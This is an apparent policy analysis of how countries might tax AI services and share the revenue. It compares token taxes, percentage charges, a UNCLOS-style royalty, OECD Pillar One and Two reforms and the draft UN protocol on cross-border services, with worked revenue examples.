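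Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed a token tax on large-scale corporate use that would spare consumers. The rate would be an unspecified fraction of a cent per unit of data. Whom the tax covers matters a great deal to a poor country, where banks, phone companies and ministries probably buy more AI than households do.

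A percentage tax on consumers' AI bills is also similar to value-added tax (VAT), which about 170 countries already charge. In the same article, Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, suggests extending VAT to digital services it does not yet cover instead of creating a new tax on AI. A country could do that without counting tokens, because the tax office only needs the invoice.

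### Three ways to check the count

Irwin and colleagues want auditors to count tokens because they expect some developers to cheat. A developer could report fewer tokens to the tax office than it charged customers for. Only the developer sees everything the model generates, so neither customers nor officials can easily check. They propose that the cloud company whose computers run the model record the tokens, work out the tax and report it to the government, moving to a more intrusive method whenever a gentler one fails.

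Cloud companies already record how much computing each client uses and whether it is for training or for running models. If the law also required them to log tokens, a tax office could start by comparing their logs with the developer's returns. But a log of the model's answers wouldn't settle the count, because the same text can often be split into tokens in several valid ways. A developer could also secretly run a cheaper model than the one it sells. Irwin and colleagues suggest research on watermarks that would reveal the token count and the type of model, and on secure hardware that would certify the number of tokens as the model produced them.

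If the outside check failed, the developer would pay a norm rate, an idea borrowed from Norway's taxation of oil. An independent commission would work out the average number of tokens per request for each type of model and each language. A developer that reported suspiciously few tokens would pay as if it had used the average. Developers whose models use more than the average could still underreport. If the norm is 1,000 tokens per request and a model uses 5,000, the developer can report 1,000 and avoid four-fifths of a per-token charge. The commission would also have to update its figures with every new model, and it would still need a reliable way to tell which model had answered.

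The last resort is to inspect the model itself. The law would require developers to show outside auditors how the model generates its output so that the auditors could confirm the count, but this would expose trade secrets. Irwin and colleagues describe both the outside check and the norm rate as unsolved problems, so a government that adopted the tax now would have to start with inspection. In their comparison of taxes, they still rate the token tax "high" for auditability, which is too generous because the tax currently depends on the method they most want to avoid.

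The cloud company is also a weaker check when it belongs to the developer, as at Google, which runs its Gemini models in its own data centres. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to a combined company, but the developer would then keep the log meant to verify its own returns. For a percentage tax, ordinary audit methods may work better. An auditor can compare a developer's declared sales with card payments and business customers' accounts, without counting tokens.

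Auditing is harder across borders. Kenya would have little power to make an American company let auditors inspect its models. If the US government owed the royalty instead of the company, the American tax office would do the auditing, with much better access to the companies. But the US government would owe less if the count was too low, so recipient states would need their own figures, for example from VAT returns, to check the American total.

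### Use that is hard to count or price

Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and the customer sees only the answer. Suppose an answer takes 500 visible tokens and 4,500 hidden ones. At a charge of $1 per million tokens, the developer owes half a cent if it counts all the tokens, but a twentieth of a cent if it leaves out the hidden ones. Irwin and colleagues hope that auditors can learn to estimate the hidden count from the question and the answer. Charging a percentage of the bill avoids the problem, because the charge on a 5-cent answer is the same whether it took 500 tokens or 5,000.

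The same sentence can need more tokens in one language than in another. The languages that need more tend to have less text online, and many of them are spoken in recipient states. If a message takes 100 tokens in English and 250 in Amharic, a charge per token taxes the Amharic speaker two and a half times as much. A charge set as a percentage of the bill has the same effect if the developer bills by the token, because the Amharic bill is two and a half times as high. Separate norm rates for each language, which Irwin and colleagues favour, would correct the tax but not the higher bill.

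Developers also decide how their models split text into tokens, so they can shrink the base of a per-token charge. A developer that fitted 25% more text into each token would need 20% fewer tokens and owe 20% less for the same service. Irwin and colleagues are not very worried about this, because they expect the incentive to use fewer tokens to save energy. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, is more sceptical. He told Bloomberg Government that it is hard to say what one token is, and that a government that can't identify the base of a tax is "in trouble".

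A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own machines has no token bill to tax. Irwin and colleagues treat this as evasion and suggest an international register of advanced chips, along with hardware that can report how its owner uses it. The problem is smaller than they imply if the tax covers only final consumption, because most of these companies would be exempt. It becomes serious if a government taxes business use, as Steyer proposed, because the largest users could then avoid the tax by hosting their own models.

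Under a royalty on worldwide use, a frontier state could owe money for the use of open models, even though its developers neither charge for that use nor observe it. Exempting open models seems right, because they already give recipient states something for free and a royalty would give frontier states a reason to discourage their release.

Irwin and colleagues do not discuss bundles or free services. Suppose a software company sells an office suite for $20 a month, or for $30 with an AI assistant. The assistant is worth about $10, so a 5% tax on it is 50 cents. If the company stops selling the cheaper version, the assistant no longer has a separate price, and the company can claim that it is worth $2. A tax office could instead value the assistant at what the tokens it uses would cost if bought separately.

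A royalty set as a share of revenue would have to count advertising revenue to collect anything from a free chatbot that carries advertising. If the chatbot carries no advertising, only a charge per token would collect anything.

Developers also use their own models, for instance to write software, without selling anything. Article 82 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, quoted in Sodir's *Areas beyond 200 nautical miles*, offers a precedent. It sets a royalty on some offshore oil and minerals but exempts resources "used in connection with exploitation", such as gas that powers the platform. By analogy, a developer would owe nothing on tokens it used to build and run its models.

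A royalty on sales would miss a developer that keeps its best model off the market and uses it to design drugs or trade shares. An agreement could treat this internal use as a sale at the price outside customers pay, but a model with no outside customers has no such price. Negotiators might have to use the price of the most similar model on sale, which would probably be too low.

### Charging per token or taking a share of revenue

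A royalty charged per token and one charged as a share of revenue respond differently to price changes. If a customer buys 10 million tokens for $100, a royalty of 50 cents per million tokens and a 5% share of revenue both come to $5. If the price of those tokens falls to $50, the per-token royalty is still $5, but the revenue share drops to $2.50.

| What happens | Customer's bill | Charge of 50 cents per million tokens | 5% of revenue |
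|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens at $10 per million | $100 | $5 | $5 |
| Price falls to $1, customer buys 50 million | $50 | $25 | $2.50 |
| Price rises to $20 for a better model, customer buys 10 million | $200 | $5 | $10 |

A fixed charge per token grows to half the bill when the price falls, which would drive many customers away. It also raises nothing extra when a better model earns the developer twice as much.

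Irwin and colleagues argue that tokens are a steadier base than the calculations behind them, because a more efficient model needs fewer calculations per token, which reduces a charge per calculation but not a charge per token. This holds for a fixed sum per token, but they propose a percentage of the customer's bill. If competition forced a developer to pass its savings on to customers, the token tax would fall too.

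A share of revenue is probably the better basis for a treaty. States would not have to agree on what a token is or set a separate rate for each model, and financial auditors already check companies' revenue. States could also collect from companies that report no profit. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. The drawback is that a 5% royalty increases the losses of a company that is already losing money.

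Negotiators would have to decide whose revenue is subject to the royalty. If an app company buys $60 of tokens from a model developer and sells subscriptions for $100, a royalty on both sales covers $160 of revenue for a service that costs the customer $100. A royalty on only the model developer's sale covers $60 and is easier for the frontier state to collect, since the app company may be in another country. A small charge per token could then apply only to free services.

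### Whether a country may charge customs duty on AI

A government that wants to tax foreign AI might prefer a customs duty to a consumption tax. Jose (2026) writes in *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* that many developing countries lack strong tax systems and would rather collect duties if they could. Until this year, the e-commerce moratorium stood in the way. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) had regularly renewed this promise not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions" since 1998.

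The moratorium expired in March 2026, when ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, failed to agree on an extension. The United States wanted to extend it by nearly five years, while Brazil and Türkiye wanted two years. The U.S. Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Türkiye for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members had accepted.

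The moratorium may still return, since members restored it after earlier lapses in 1999 and 2003. Jose reports that Türkiye said in May it would not block a temporary extension. But the WTO's General Council ended a meeting in October without a decision on the matter, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

While the moratorium was in force, members could not enforce it through the WTO's dispute system, and they never agreed on what it covered. On the narrowest reading, it covered only the signal that carries the data, so a country could have charged duty on the content of a model's answer. A middle reading covered digital versions of things people once bought in physical form, such as software, which might include a downloaded model but probably not a chatbot service. The broadest reading covered everything sent over a network and would have ruled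 out any customs duty on foreign AI services.

The moratorium covered customs duties and not internal taxes, so it did not apply to a VAT or token tax that treats domestic and foreign developers alike. The line between the two is not always clear. Jose notes that a duty on a digital service might in practice have to be a tax on consumption or sales. A tax with a revenue threshold that only foreign companies reach could also prompt discrimination complaints under WTO rules on services.

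Many countries have made narrower promises that outlast the moratorium. Sixty-seven WTO members have adopted an agreement that permanently bars duties on transmissions between them, including the content transmitted, and 23 members have made a similar pledge that took effect on 8 May. Several others have promised the United States in trade deals never to charge such duties. The 67-member agreement is still not formally part of the WTO's rules. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that the US disputes the director-general's authority to act as the agreement's depositary, the official who keeps the treaty documents.

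To charge a duty, a country free of such promises would still have to decide when a model's answer enters the country, what it is worth and where it comes from. If a Kenyan asks a question of an American model running in a Frankfurt data centre, the answer could count as American or German. Indonesia is the only WTO member known to have created tariff lines for digital goods, and it set the rate at zero. A consumption tax looks easier to apply, although the United States has threatened to retaliate against digital taxes too.

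### A royalty that states owe

A royalty owed by the frontier state avoids these problems, because the recipient charges nothing at its border. The closest model is Article 82 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which applies to oil, gas and minerals from the part of a country's continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from shore. Coastal states with wide shelves kept the right to exploit these resources and accepted that other countries would get a share.

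The coastal state owes nothing for a site's first five years of production. In the sixth year it owes 1% of the value or volume of what the site produces. The rate then rises by one percentage point a year to 7% in the twelfth year and stays there. The state pays through the International Seabed Authority, an intergovernmental body that is supposed to share the money among the convention's members.

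The same schedule for an AI service that earns $10 billion every year would look like this:

| Year of service | Rate | Royalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0% | $0 |
| 6 | 1% | $100 million |
| 7 | 2% | $200 million |
| 8 | 3% | $300 million |
| 9 | 4% | $400 million |
| 10 | 5% | $500 million |
| 11 | 6% | $600 million |
| 12 and later | 7% | $700 million |

Over 20 years, the frontier state would owe $8.4 billion on $200 billion of sales, or 4.2%. The five royalty-free years would cost recipients less in a growing industry than they do in oil, because an oil field often produces most in its early years. If the AI service's sales doubled every year from $10 billion instead of staying flat, sales in the sixth year would be $320 billion, more than in the five free years combined.

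An AI agreement would need an equivalent of the site. If each model counted as a site, no frontier state would pay, because developers replace their models long before payments would start in the sixth year. If each service counted, ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, would enter its sixth year in late 2027, but a company could return to year one by relaunching its service under a new name. Giving each frontier state one start date for all its developers would solve both problems.

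Article 82 exempts a developing state from paying on a mineral if it is a net importer of that mineral. In the AI version, a developing state that hosted a frontier developer would owe nothing as long as it bought more model use from abroad than it sold abroad. India might qualify, but China probably would not, because the leading American services are not officially available there.

No state appears to have paid anything under Article 82, more than forty years after governments adopted the convention. The International Seabed Authority's audited *ISA Financial Statements 2025* (2026) show revenue of $12.9 million for 2024 and $15.3 million for 2025. Most of it came from members' assessed contributions to the organisation's running costs, and none came from royalties. The United States, the largest frontier state in AI, has never ratified the convention.

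The first payment will probably come from Bay du Nord, an oil project about 500 km off Newfoundland led by the Norwegian company Equinor. A spokesperson for Canada's finance minister expects it to be the first project to trigger the obligation, according to CP24's *Ottawa agrees to cover Bay du Nord oil project's UN fees* (2026). The Canadian and provincial governments approved the development plan on 20 November, and the companies' final investment decision is due in early 2027, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Canada and Newfoundland and Labrador advance the Bay du Nord project* (2026). If oil flows in 2031, the target reported in Xinhua's *Canada approves development plan for major offshore oil project* (2026), Canada would first owe a payment in about 2036.

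How much Canada will owe is uncertain, partly because Article 82 does not specify whether the rate applies to revenue before or after costs. gCaptain, a shipping news site, estimated the bill at about $1 billion for 400 million barrels sold at $80 over 15 years, assuming that costs are not deducted. Equal annual output would bring in $2.13 billion a year, and the rates for years 6 to 15 add up to 49%, which gives $1.05 billion. If costs equalled half of revenue and were deductible, Canada would owe half as much. An AI agreement that also left the treatment of costs unspecified would leave billions in dispute, because developers' costs are so high.

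The convention also lets each state decide who within the country should pay, a question Terrell examines for Canada in *International Royalties on the Extended Continental Shelf*. The federal government has agreed to pay Bay du Nord's fees, which provincial officials say could reach $1 billion. Danielle LaBrash, an analyst at the International Institute for Sustainable Development, told CP24 that this was a subsidy to an oil company. In India, by contrast, the company that holds the lease must pay the government the amount in advance, according to Lawgist's text of *The Offshore Areas Mineral (Development and Regulation) Act*.

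A frontier state would face the same choice. If its taxpayers pay the royalty, AI developers have no new cost to pass on to customers in recipient states, but they also keep all their profits, and voters may well object, as LaBrash did. If the developers pay it, the money comes from the industry that earns it, but they may raise their prices.

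## Taxing AI profits and reassigning them between countries

Unlike a royalty, a profit tax takes nothing from a developer that is losing money. It is also closer than a charge on chips or tokens to a tax on economic rent, which a sharing scheme is meant to capture. But governments have to agree on which country may tax a profit, and the present rules assign most of the profit from digital services to the country where the company is based.

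### Why the customer's country collects so little

A country taxes the profits of resident companies, but it usually taxes a foreign company's profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, such as an office or a factory. This rule dates from the 1920s, when a company could rarely sell much abroad without local staff, and thousands of bilateral tax treaties still contain it. Facebook has about 65 million users in Bangladesh but no office there, according to Human Rights Watch. An AI developer can also sell subscriptions in a country without having an office there.

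A multinational's home country gains most from the current way of taxing corporate profits. According to the Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, Google pays over 80% of its corporate taxes in the United States but earns less than half its revenue there.

Even where a company has an office, it can move its profit elsewhere. Suppose an American developer sells $100 million of subscriptions through a German subsidiary, which spends $30 million on staff and computing. At a 30% tax rate, Germany would collect $21 million on the remaining $70 million. But the developer has transferred the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a country with a 5% rate, which charges the German subsidiary a licence fee of $65 million. Germany now collects $1.5 million and the low-tax country $3.25 million. Tax law requires related companies to charge each other what unrelated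 companies would pay, but no developer sells the full rights to its best model to an unrelated company, so a tax inspector has no market price to compare with the fee.

Tørsløv and colleagues estimate that multinationals shift offshore around 40% of the profits they make outside their home countries. The Windfall Trust cites this study but applies the figure to all global corporate profits, of which the share shifted is much smaller. The Trust puts the cost to governments at $100–240 billion a year, while Bajpai (2026), in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*, gives $311 billion.

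### Where the AI industry makes its profit

So far the companies that supply AI developers have made much more profit than the developers. In the financial year ending in January 2025, Nvidia reported an operating profit of $81.5 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion, a margin of 62%. Ramzanali noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had no profits to tax.

A hypothetical chain of three companies shows what a 25% profit tax would collect in such an industry. Customers pay a developer $100, the developer rents computing from a cloud firm, and the cloud firm buys its chips from a chipmaker. For simplicity, the cloud firm deducts the full price of the chips at once.

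| Company | Revenue | Paid to its supplier | Other costs | Profit | Tax at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $100 | $80 | $60 | −$40 | $0 |
| Cloud firm | $80 | $40 | $25 | $15 | $3.75 |
| Chipmaker | $40 | $0 | $15 | $25 | $6.25 |

The government collects $10 in tax, although the three companies together have made no profit. The developer's investors cover its $40 loss, which becomes its suppliers' profit. If the investors stopped covering such losses, the developer would rent less computing and much of the tax revenue would disappear. A sharing scheme that relied on chip profits would therefore depend on investors' willingness to finance AI developers.

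Losses also delay the tax after a developer becomes profitable, because companies can usually deduct past losses from later profits. A developer that loses $10 billion a year for four years and then earns $20 billion a year could owe nothing until its seventh year. The United States limits the deduction to 80% of a year's taxable profit, so it would tax $4 billion of the fifth year's profit. An interstate agreement could set a similar limit if recipient states wanted revenue sooner.

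Google is harder to place in the chain because it designs chips, runs a cloud business and develops models. It can deduct the cost of its AI research from its advertising profits, so a tax on "AI profit" alone would require dividing its accounts. The main international proposals avoid this by applying to a group's total profits or to those of a broad line of business.

### Pillar One: a quarter of the residual profit

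In 2021 more than 135 countries, in talks run by the OECD, agreed on a reform with two parts. Pillar One would let market countries, where a company's customers are, tax some of its profit even if it has no office there. It treats a profit of 10% of revenue as normal. Anything above that is residual profit, and the right to tax a quarter of it would pass to market countries in proportion to sales. If *R* is the company's worldwide revenue, *P* its profit, *S* its sales in a given country and *t* that country's tax rate, the country collects

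*t* × 25% × (*P* − 10% × *R*) × *S* / *R*

A company with $100 billion in revenue and $40 billion in profit would have a normal profit of $10 billion and a residual profit of $30 billion, of which the formula would reassign $7.5 billion. A country with 2% of the sales could tax $150 million of that, which would raise $37.5 million at a 25% rate. If every market country taxed at that rate, together they would collect about $1.9 billion. A 5% royalty on the company's revenue would raise $5 billion.

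The yield also depends heavily on the margin:

| Profit on $100 billion of revenue | Residual profit | Reassigned profit | Tax for a country with 2% of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion or less | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | $2.5 billion | $12.5 million |
| $40 billion | $30 billion | $7.5 billion | $37.5 million |

When the profit doubles from $20 billion to $40 billion, the tax triples. A company that makes a loss or a thin profit owes market countries nothing, however many customers it has there.

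The OECD's design applies only to groups with more than €20 billion in revenue, and it reduces the amount reassigned to countries that already tax some of the group's residual profit. The home country is a market too, so if half the sales are at home, half of the $7.5 billion stays there.

For AI, the division of reassigned profit would depend heavily on who counts as the customer. Nvidia's largest customers are American cloud companies. If the rules treated a chip sale as taking place where the data centre is, most of the reassigned chip profit would stay in the United States or go to other countries with many data centres. A Nigerian who pays for a chatbot is a customer of the chatbot's developer, which may have no profit to reassign. Nigeria would get a share of the chip profit only if the rules traced each chip to the people who used the services running on it, which seems barely practical.

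Pillar One is not in force. It has stalled, mainly because of American objections. In February, Rawal (2026) doubted in *Taxation of digital services* that governments would finalise it.

### Pillar Two: a 15% minimum

Pillar Two is meant to reduce the gains from profit shifting. It sets a minimum tax of 15% in each country where a group earns profits, for groups with at least €750 million in revenue. If a subsidiary earns $1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%, the country collects $50 million and the group owes a top-up of $100 million. The low-tax country can collect the top-up. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can.

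This last group of countries divides the money according to where the company has employees and physical assets, without counting customers. A country whose residents buy subscriptions from a developer with no local staff gets nothing from Pillar Two. The minimum tax can still help a sharing scheme by giving a frontier state more revenue to share. It has been less useful for AI since January 2026, when an OECD deal exempted American multinationals from most of it.

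### Raising both numbers

The Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on the economic effects of AI, proposes to turn the two pillars into a progressive tax on the largest and most profitable companies. Market countries' share of residual profit would rise from 25% to 30%, 40% or 50%. The minimum tax rate would rise from 15% to perhaps 25%, which is higher than most countries' ordinary corporate tax rate, so the most profitable multinationals would generally pay a higher rate than small local businesses. Each country would still set its own rates for smaller companies.

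The two changes would help different countries. For the company with $40 billion in profit, a 50% share would reassign $15 billion, and the country with 2% of the sales would collect $75 million instead of $37.5 million. The higher minimum rate would not increase that country's revenue. Apple and Google each pay about 15.6% of their profits in tax worldwide, according to the Trust. If the company in the example paid that rate in every country, a 25% minimum would raise its tax bill from $6.2 billion to $10 billion. The extra $3.8 billion would go mostly to its home country and to the low-tax countries where it books profits.

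The Trust cites an OECD estimate that the 15% minimum would raise $155–190 billion a year. Its own ballpark estimate is that a 25% minimum would raise at least $400 billion a year more than governments collect now. A large increase is plausible, because the EU Tax Observatory, which the Trust also cites, found that raising the rate to 21% could increase the European Union's minimum-tax revenue from about €80 billion to nearly €170 billion a year. But the $400 billion would come from large companies in every industry, so only part of it would be AI revenue. The estimate also assumes the participation of countries that have since exempted American companies.

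The Trust's claim that a larger share for market countries would not change the total tax collected is true only if the countries that gain and lose the profit have the same tax rate. If profit moves from a country with a 5% rate to one with a 25% rate, the company pays more tax. In 2023 the OECD expected Pillar One to increase worldwide revenue by $17–32 billion a year for this reason.

The paper acknowledges that many economists think corporate taxes discourage investment, and that companies would have a reason to split up to stay under the thresholds. (Creating more subsidiaries would not help, because the pillars count the whole group's revenue, but a real break-up might.) It also predicts that tax experts will be deeply sceptical that governments would agree to higher numbers, since the existing ones were already a hard-won compromise. It describes the idea as a long-term strategy that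 might become possible after an economic crisis caused by AI.

### The UN's rules for cross-border services

While Pillar One stalled, African governments took the question to the United Nations, where every country has a seat. In 2022, Nigeria and the rest of the African Group, a bloc of 54 states, won a resolution that led to negotiations on a UN tax convention. The protocol on cross-border services, a separate treaty under the convention, would let countries tax foreign companies that sell services to their residents. The negotiators published the first complete draft of the protocol on 20 July 2026.

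The draft covers fees for services, insurance premiums and "automated digital services", which a company provides over the internet with minimal human involvement. EY's *UN releases draft Framework Convention on International Tax Cooperation* (2026) gives examples from the draft's open-ended list of these services: online advertising, social media, search engines and cloud computing. The draft therefore clearly covers renting computing power to a foreign customer. AI is not on the list, but a chatbot subscription fits the definition well.

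At the August session, the African Group asked for the definition to name AI services and for "minimal human involvement" to become "no or minimal human involvement", so that it plainly includes AI that works without people, according to Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026). Russia supported naming AI. The United Arab Emirates thought the definition was already too broad and wanted a minimum revenue or transaction size.

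The protocol probably doesn't cover two ways of selling AI. Chips are physical products, so it doesn't apply to a chipmaker's profits on exports. The draft also excludes royalties in the tax-treaty sense of payments for the use of intellectual property. A bank that licenses a model and runs it on its own computers might be paying such a royalty, while one that uses the same model over the internet is buying a service.

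For digital services, the users' country could take a percentage of the whole payment (gross taxation). The local customer or its bank would normally withhold the tax before sending the money abroad. The draft leaves the maximum rate blank. In *Submission Related to Workstream 1*, Latif (2026) proposed 5% for automated digital services on behalf of a University of Nairobi research committee. The company could instead choose net taxation and pay the country's ordinary corporate tax on a "reasonable allocation" of its profits.

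This choice matters a great deal for AI developers. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in worldwide revenue sells $200 million of services in a country with a 30% corporate tax. The draft does not define a reasonable allocation, so the table shows two possibilities. The first assigns the country profit in proportion to sales there. The second uses the formula in the UN's existing model treaty, which assigns only 30% of that amount.

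| Method | Developer's margin is 40% | Margin is 10% | Developer makes a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of gross payments | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Net tax, all profit in proportion to sales | $24 million | $6 million | $0 |
| Net tax, UN model formula | $7.2 million | $1.8 million | $0 |
| Pillar One | $4.5 million | $0 | $0 |

A developer that loses money would choose net taxation and pay nothing. If all profit were assigned to countries by sales, a developer with a 40% margin would choose the gross tax and pay $10 million instead of $24 million. The country always receives the smaller sum unless the rules restrict the choice. In an unofficial United Nations (2026) transcript of the August session, Latif suggests requiring companies to choose before the tax year begins and keep to that choice for at least three years. Withholding would continue in the meantime, with a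 refund if the final bill was lower, so the country would not have to pursue a company with no assets there for unpaid tax.

Britain, France, Italy, Japan and several others object to gross taxation because it ignores costs and can exceed a company's whole profit. On a $100 sale with a profit of $3, a 5% gross tax leaves the seller with a $2 loss. The African Group replies that countries need withholding when they cannot realistically audit a foreign company's profits. Both arguments have merit. Gross taxation is unusually hard to defend for AI developers because so many of them make losses, but a country that accepts net taxation might wait years for its first payment and would then depend on accounts prepared abroad.

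*The UN Tax Convention draft protocol on cross-border services*, from ICTD, a research centre on taxation in developing countries, identifies two ways to avoid the tax. A company could place a few employees in the country, because the draft might then let the country tax only the income those employees generate. A group could also sell through a subsidiary that earns little profit, because the net method does not take the whole group's profits into account. The German subsidiary with the $65 million licence fee could use this second method under the UN rules.

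More than one country might also claim the right to tax the same payment. If a German company pays for a chatbot that its staff in Nairobi use, Germany could claim the tax because the payment comes from there, and Kenya because the users are there. ICTD is not sure that the draft's order of priority would settle such cases. Countries also disagree on the underlying question of whether customers create value at all. In the February debate described in Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention*, a page of running updates, Italy argued that customers create value only when they contribute something such as data, and Kenya answered that demand creates value too. Chatbot users would often meet even Italy's test, because some developers train models on their conversations.

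The protocol may limit national AI taxes as well as permit them. It covers digital services taxes and other charges that work like an income tax, but excludes VAT and other general consumption taxes. A token tax that applied only to AI would not be a general consumption tax, so the protocol's maximum rate would cap it if negotiators treated it as a tax on the developer's income.

### Where the talks stand

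The sixth negotiating session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and runs until 10 December. According to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*, the first week covered the framework convention, the main treaty to which the protocol belongs, and negotiators had released a revised draft of it on 16 November. Three more sessions are due in 2027, and the final texts are to go to the UN General Assembly that September.

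The largest open question is how the protocol should affect existing tax treaties. ICTD calculates that bilateral treaties cover more than 80% of the world's trade in services, so a protocol that didn't change them would have little effect. European governments want each country to decide which of its treaties the protocol overrides. The African Group rejects giving countries full freedom to choose, and Ghana warned in August that making the core rules optional would leave little of the protocol. Tax Justice Network reports that Ireland, speaking for all 27 EU members at the end of the first week in Nairobi, again asked for optional protocols and said that only states that expressly agree should have to change their existing commitments.

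Negotiators can adopt the protocol by a simple majority if they fail to reach consensus, but a vote can't make a country join. The United States has left the talks and says it will oppose the result. Its absence weakens the protocol for AI in particular. A country that joins must credit its own companies for tax they pay abroad under the protocol, so that the same income isn't taxed twice. The United States would have no such duty, and an American developer that paid tax in both countries might well raise its prices in the market country.

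### When tax follows sales

ICTD finds that tax treaties cover only 11% of low-income countries' services imports, compared with 83% for high-income countries. Most low-income countries can already tax most of the foreign services they buy, so treaties are not their main obstacle. Some might lose by joining a protocol that capped their rates.

They lack customers, and often the means to enforce a tax on foreign companies. Kenya has no tax treaty with the United States and has taxed foreign digital companies since 2021. Its 1.5% tax brought in only $5 million in 2024, according to Human Rights Watch. That tax and the effective 3% levy that replaced it later raised a combined $12 million in a fiscal year, or roughly 20 cents per Kenyan. These figures cover streaming, ride-hailing and online marketplaces as well as any AI, and Kenya's digital economy is relatively large.

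Broader reforms could raise far more. Public Services International and the Tax Justice Network estimate that taxing multinationals where their staff, customers and sales are would raise about $500 billion a year, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *From principles to plumbing*. Many lower-income countries would gain several times what they now collect from multinationals. But the estimate covers every industry, and the weight given to staff would help countries with many garment workers. AI developers employ few people outside the frontier states, so their profits would still be assigned mostly to countries with many paying customers.

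Suppose a poor country with 50 million people buys $10 million of services a year from the company with $100 billion in revenue and $40 billion in profit. Pillar One would let it tax $750,000 of that profit, which would yield $187,500 at a 25% rate, or less than half a cent per person. The Windfall Trust's 50% share would double that. A 5% gross tax would yield $500,000, or one cent per person.

If all market countries instead put their $1.9 billion of Pillar One tax into a pool for the 5 billion residents of recipient states, the same country would receive about $19 million, a hundred times as much. A second recipient state with the same population and 2% of the company's sales would lose half of its $37.5 million. Richer market countries would lose all of their Pillar One tax, so they would have good reason to refuse.

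The frontier state could fund the pool instead. Pillar One would leave it at least $32.5 billion of the company's profit to tax, assuming the company had not shifted any abroad. At the American federal rate of 21%, that yields $6.8 billion. Putting a quarter of that in the pool would give the poor country about $17 million without taking anything from the countries where the customers are.

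## Estimating how much a levy would raise

The examples so far used invented companies and round numbers, but a negotiator needs to know what a charge on the real industry would raise. A first estimate multiplies four numbers:

revenue = rate × base × share not evaded × share of the base that survives the charge

The last number is there because a charge raises prices and customers then buy less. Economists measure how much less with the price elasticity of demand. At an elasticity of 1, a price rise of 1% cuts the quantity sold by about 1%. Let *t* be the rate, *B* the base before the charge, *e* the share evaded and *n* the elasticity. If sellers pass the whole charge on to buyers, revenue is

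*t* × *B* × (1 − *e*) / (1 + *t*)ⁿ

A 5% charge on a base of $500 billion would raise $25 billion if nobody evaded it and the base did not shrink. Evasion of 10% would reduce that to $22.5 billion. With an elasticity of 1, the higher price would also shrink the base to about $476 billion, leaving $21.4 billion in revenue. That is about $3.60 per person per year if divided among 6 billion people, or $4.30 if divided among the 5 billion residents of recipient states in the earlier examples.

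Even $3.60 per person is a high estimate, because it assumes that frontier states give all the money away. If they passed on a quarter, each person would get 90 cents. The levy might also reduce revenue from other taxes. If companies absorbed the levy and deducted it from profits taxed at 21%, governments would lose up to $4.5 billion in corporate tax.

The formula can also be used to find the base needed to raise a given sum. Paying $100 a year to each of 6 billion people takes $600 billion. At a 5% rate, with the same evasion and elasticity, the base would have to be $14 trillion, which is more than a tenth of the world's annual output. Raising the rate on the original $500 billion base would not be enough, because at an elasticity of 1 customers spend $500 billion in total, including the levy, whatever the rate.

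### How far a higher rate helps

A state that acts alone faces a stronger reaction than a group of states, because companies can leave as well as buy less. Climate Policy Initiative's *Solidarity Levies*, a guide to national taxes that pay for global causes, warns that industries may move to places without the levy, as when airlines route flights around countries that tax tickets. The table compares an elasticity of 1 with one of 5, an illustrative figure for a state whose AI companies can easily move.

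| Rate on a $500 billion base, 10% evaded | Revenue if elasticity is 1 | Revenue if elasticity is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $21.4bn | $17.6bn |
| 20% | $75.0bn | $36.2bn |
| 50% | $150.0bn | $29.6bn |

At a rate of 5%, the two columns are close. At an elasticity of 5, revenue peaks at a rate of 25%, and a 50% levy raises less than a 20% levy. Nobody knows the true elasticity for AI, so revenue estimates are much more reliable for low rates than for high ones. Low rates may also do little harm to the tax base. Climate Policy Initiative reports that France's levy on airline tickets, which charges more for expensive seats, had no adverse effect on air traffic or tourism.

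### The size of each base in 2026

Nvidia's accounts give the best figures for AI chips. Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre sales of $75.2 billion for the quarter to 26 April and $89.0 billion for the quarter to July. Nvidia reported another $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October. The April figure was up 21% from the quarter before, which implies about $62 billion for that earlier quarter. The four quarters add up to about $334 billion. This total includes networking equipment, which accounted for $14.8 billion in the April quarter, so a levy on processors alone would have excluded about a fifth of that quarter's sales.

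Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, estimates their volumes, but the top of most of its ranges is about twice the bottom. It values Google's chips at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom, whereas the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large margin. A percentage levy on those prices would therefore charge Google less than a cloud company that buys equally powerful chips from Nvidia.

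Investment is a larger base. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) totals the 2026 spending plans of Amazon ($220 billion), Google ($195–205 billion), Microsoft ($170 billion) and Meta ($135–145 billion) at $720–740 billion. These figures cover all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses. In July, the data company FactSet put the figure near $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). If leases and prepayments explain the whole gap, including them would raise about $3 billion more a year at a 5% rate.

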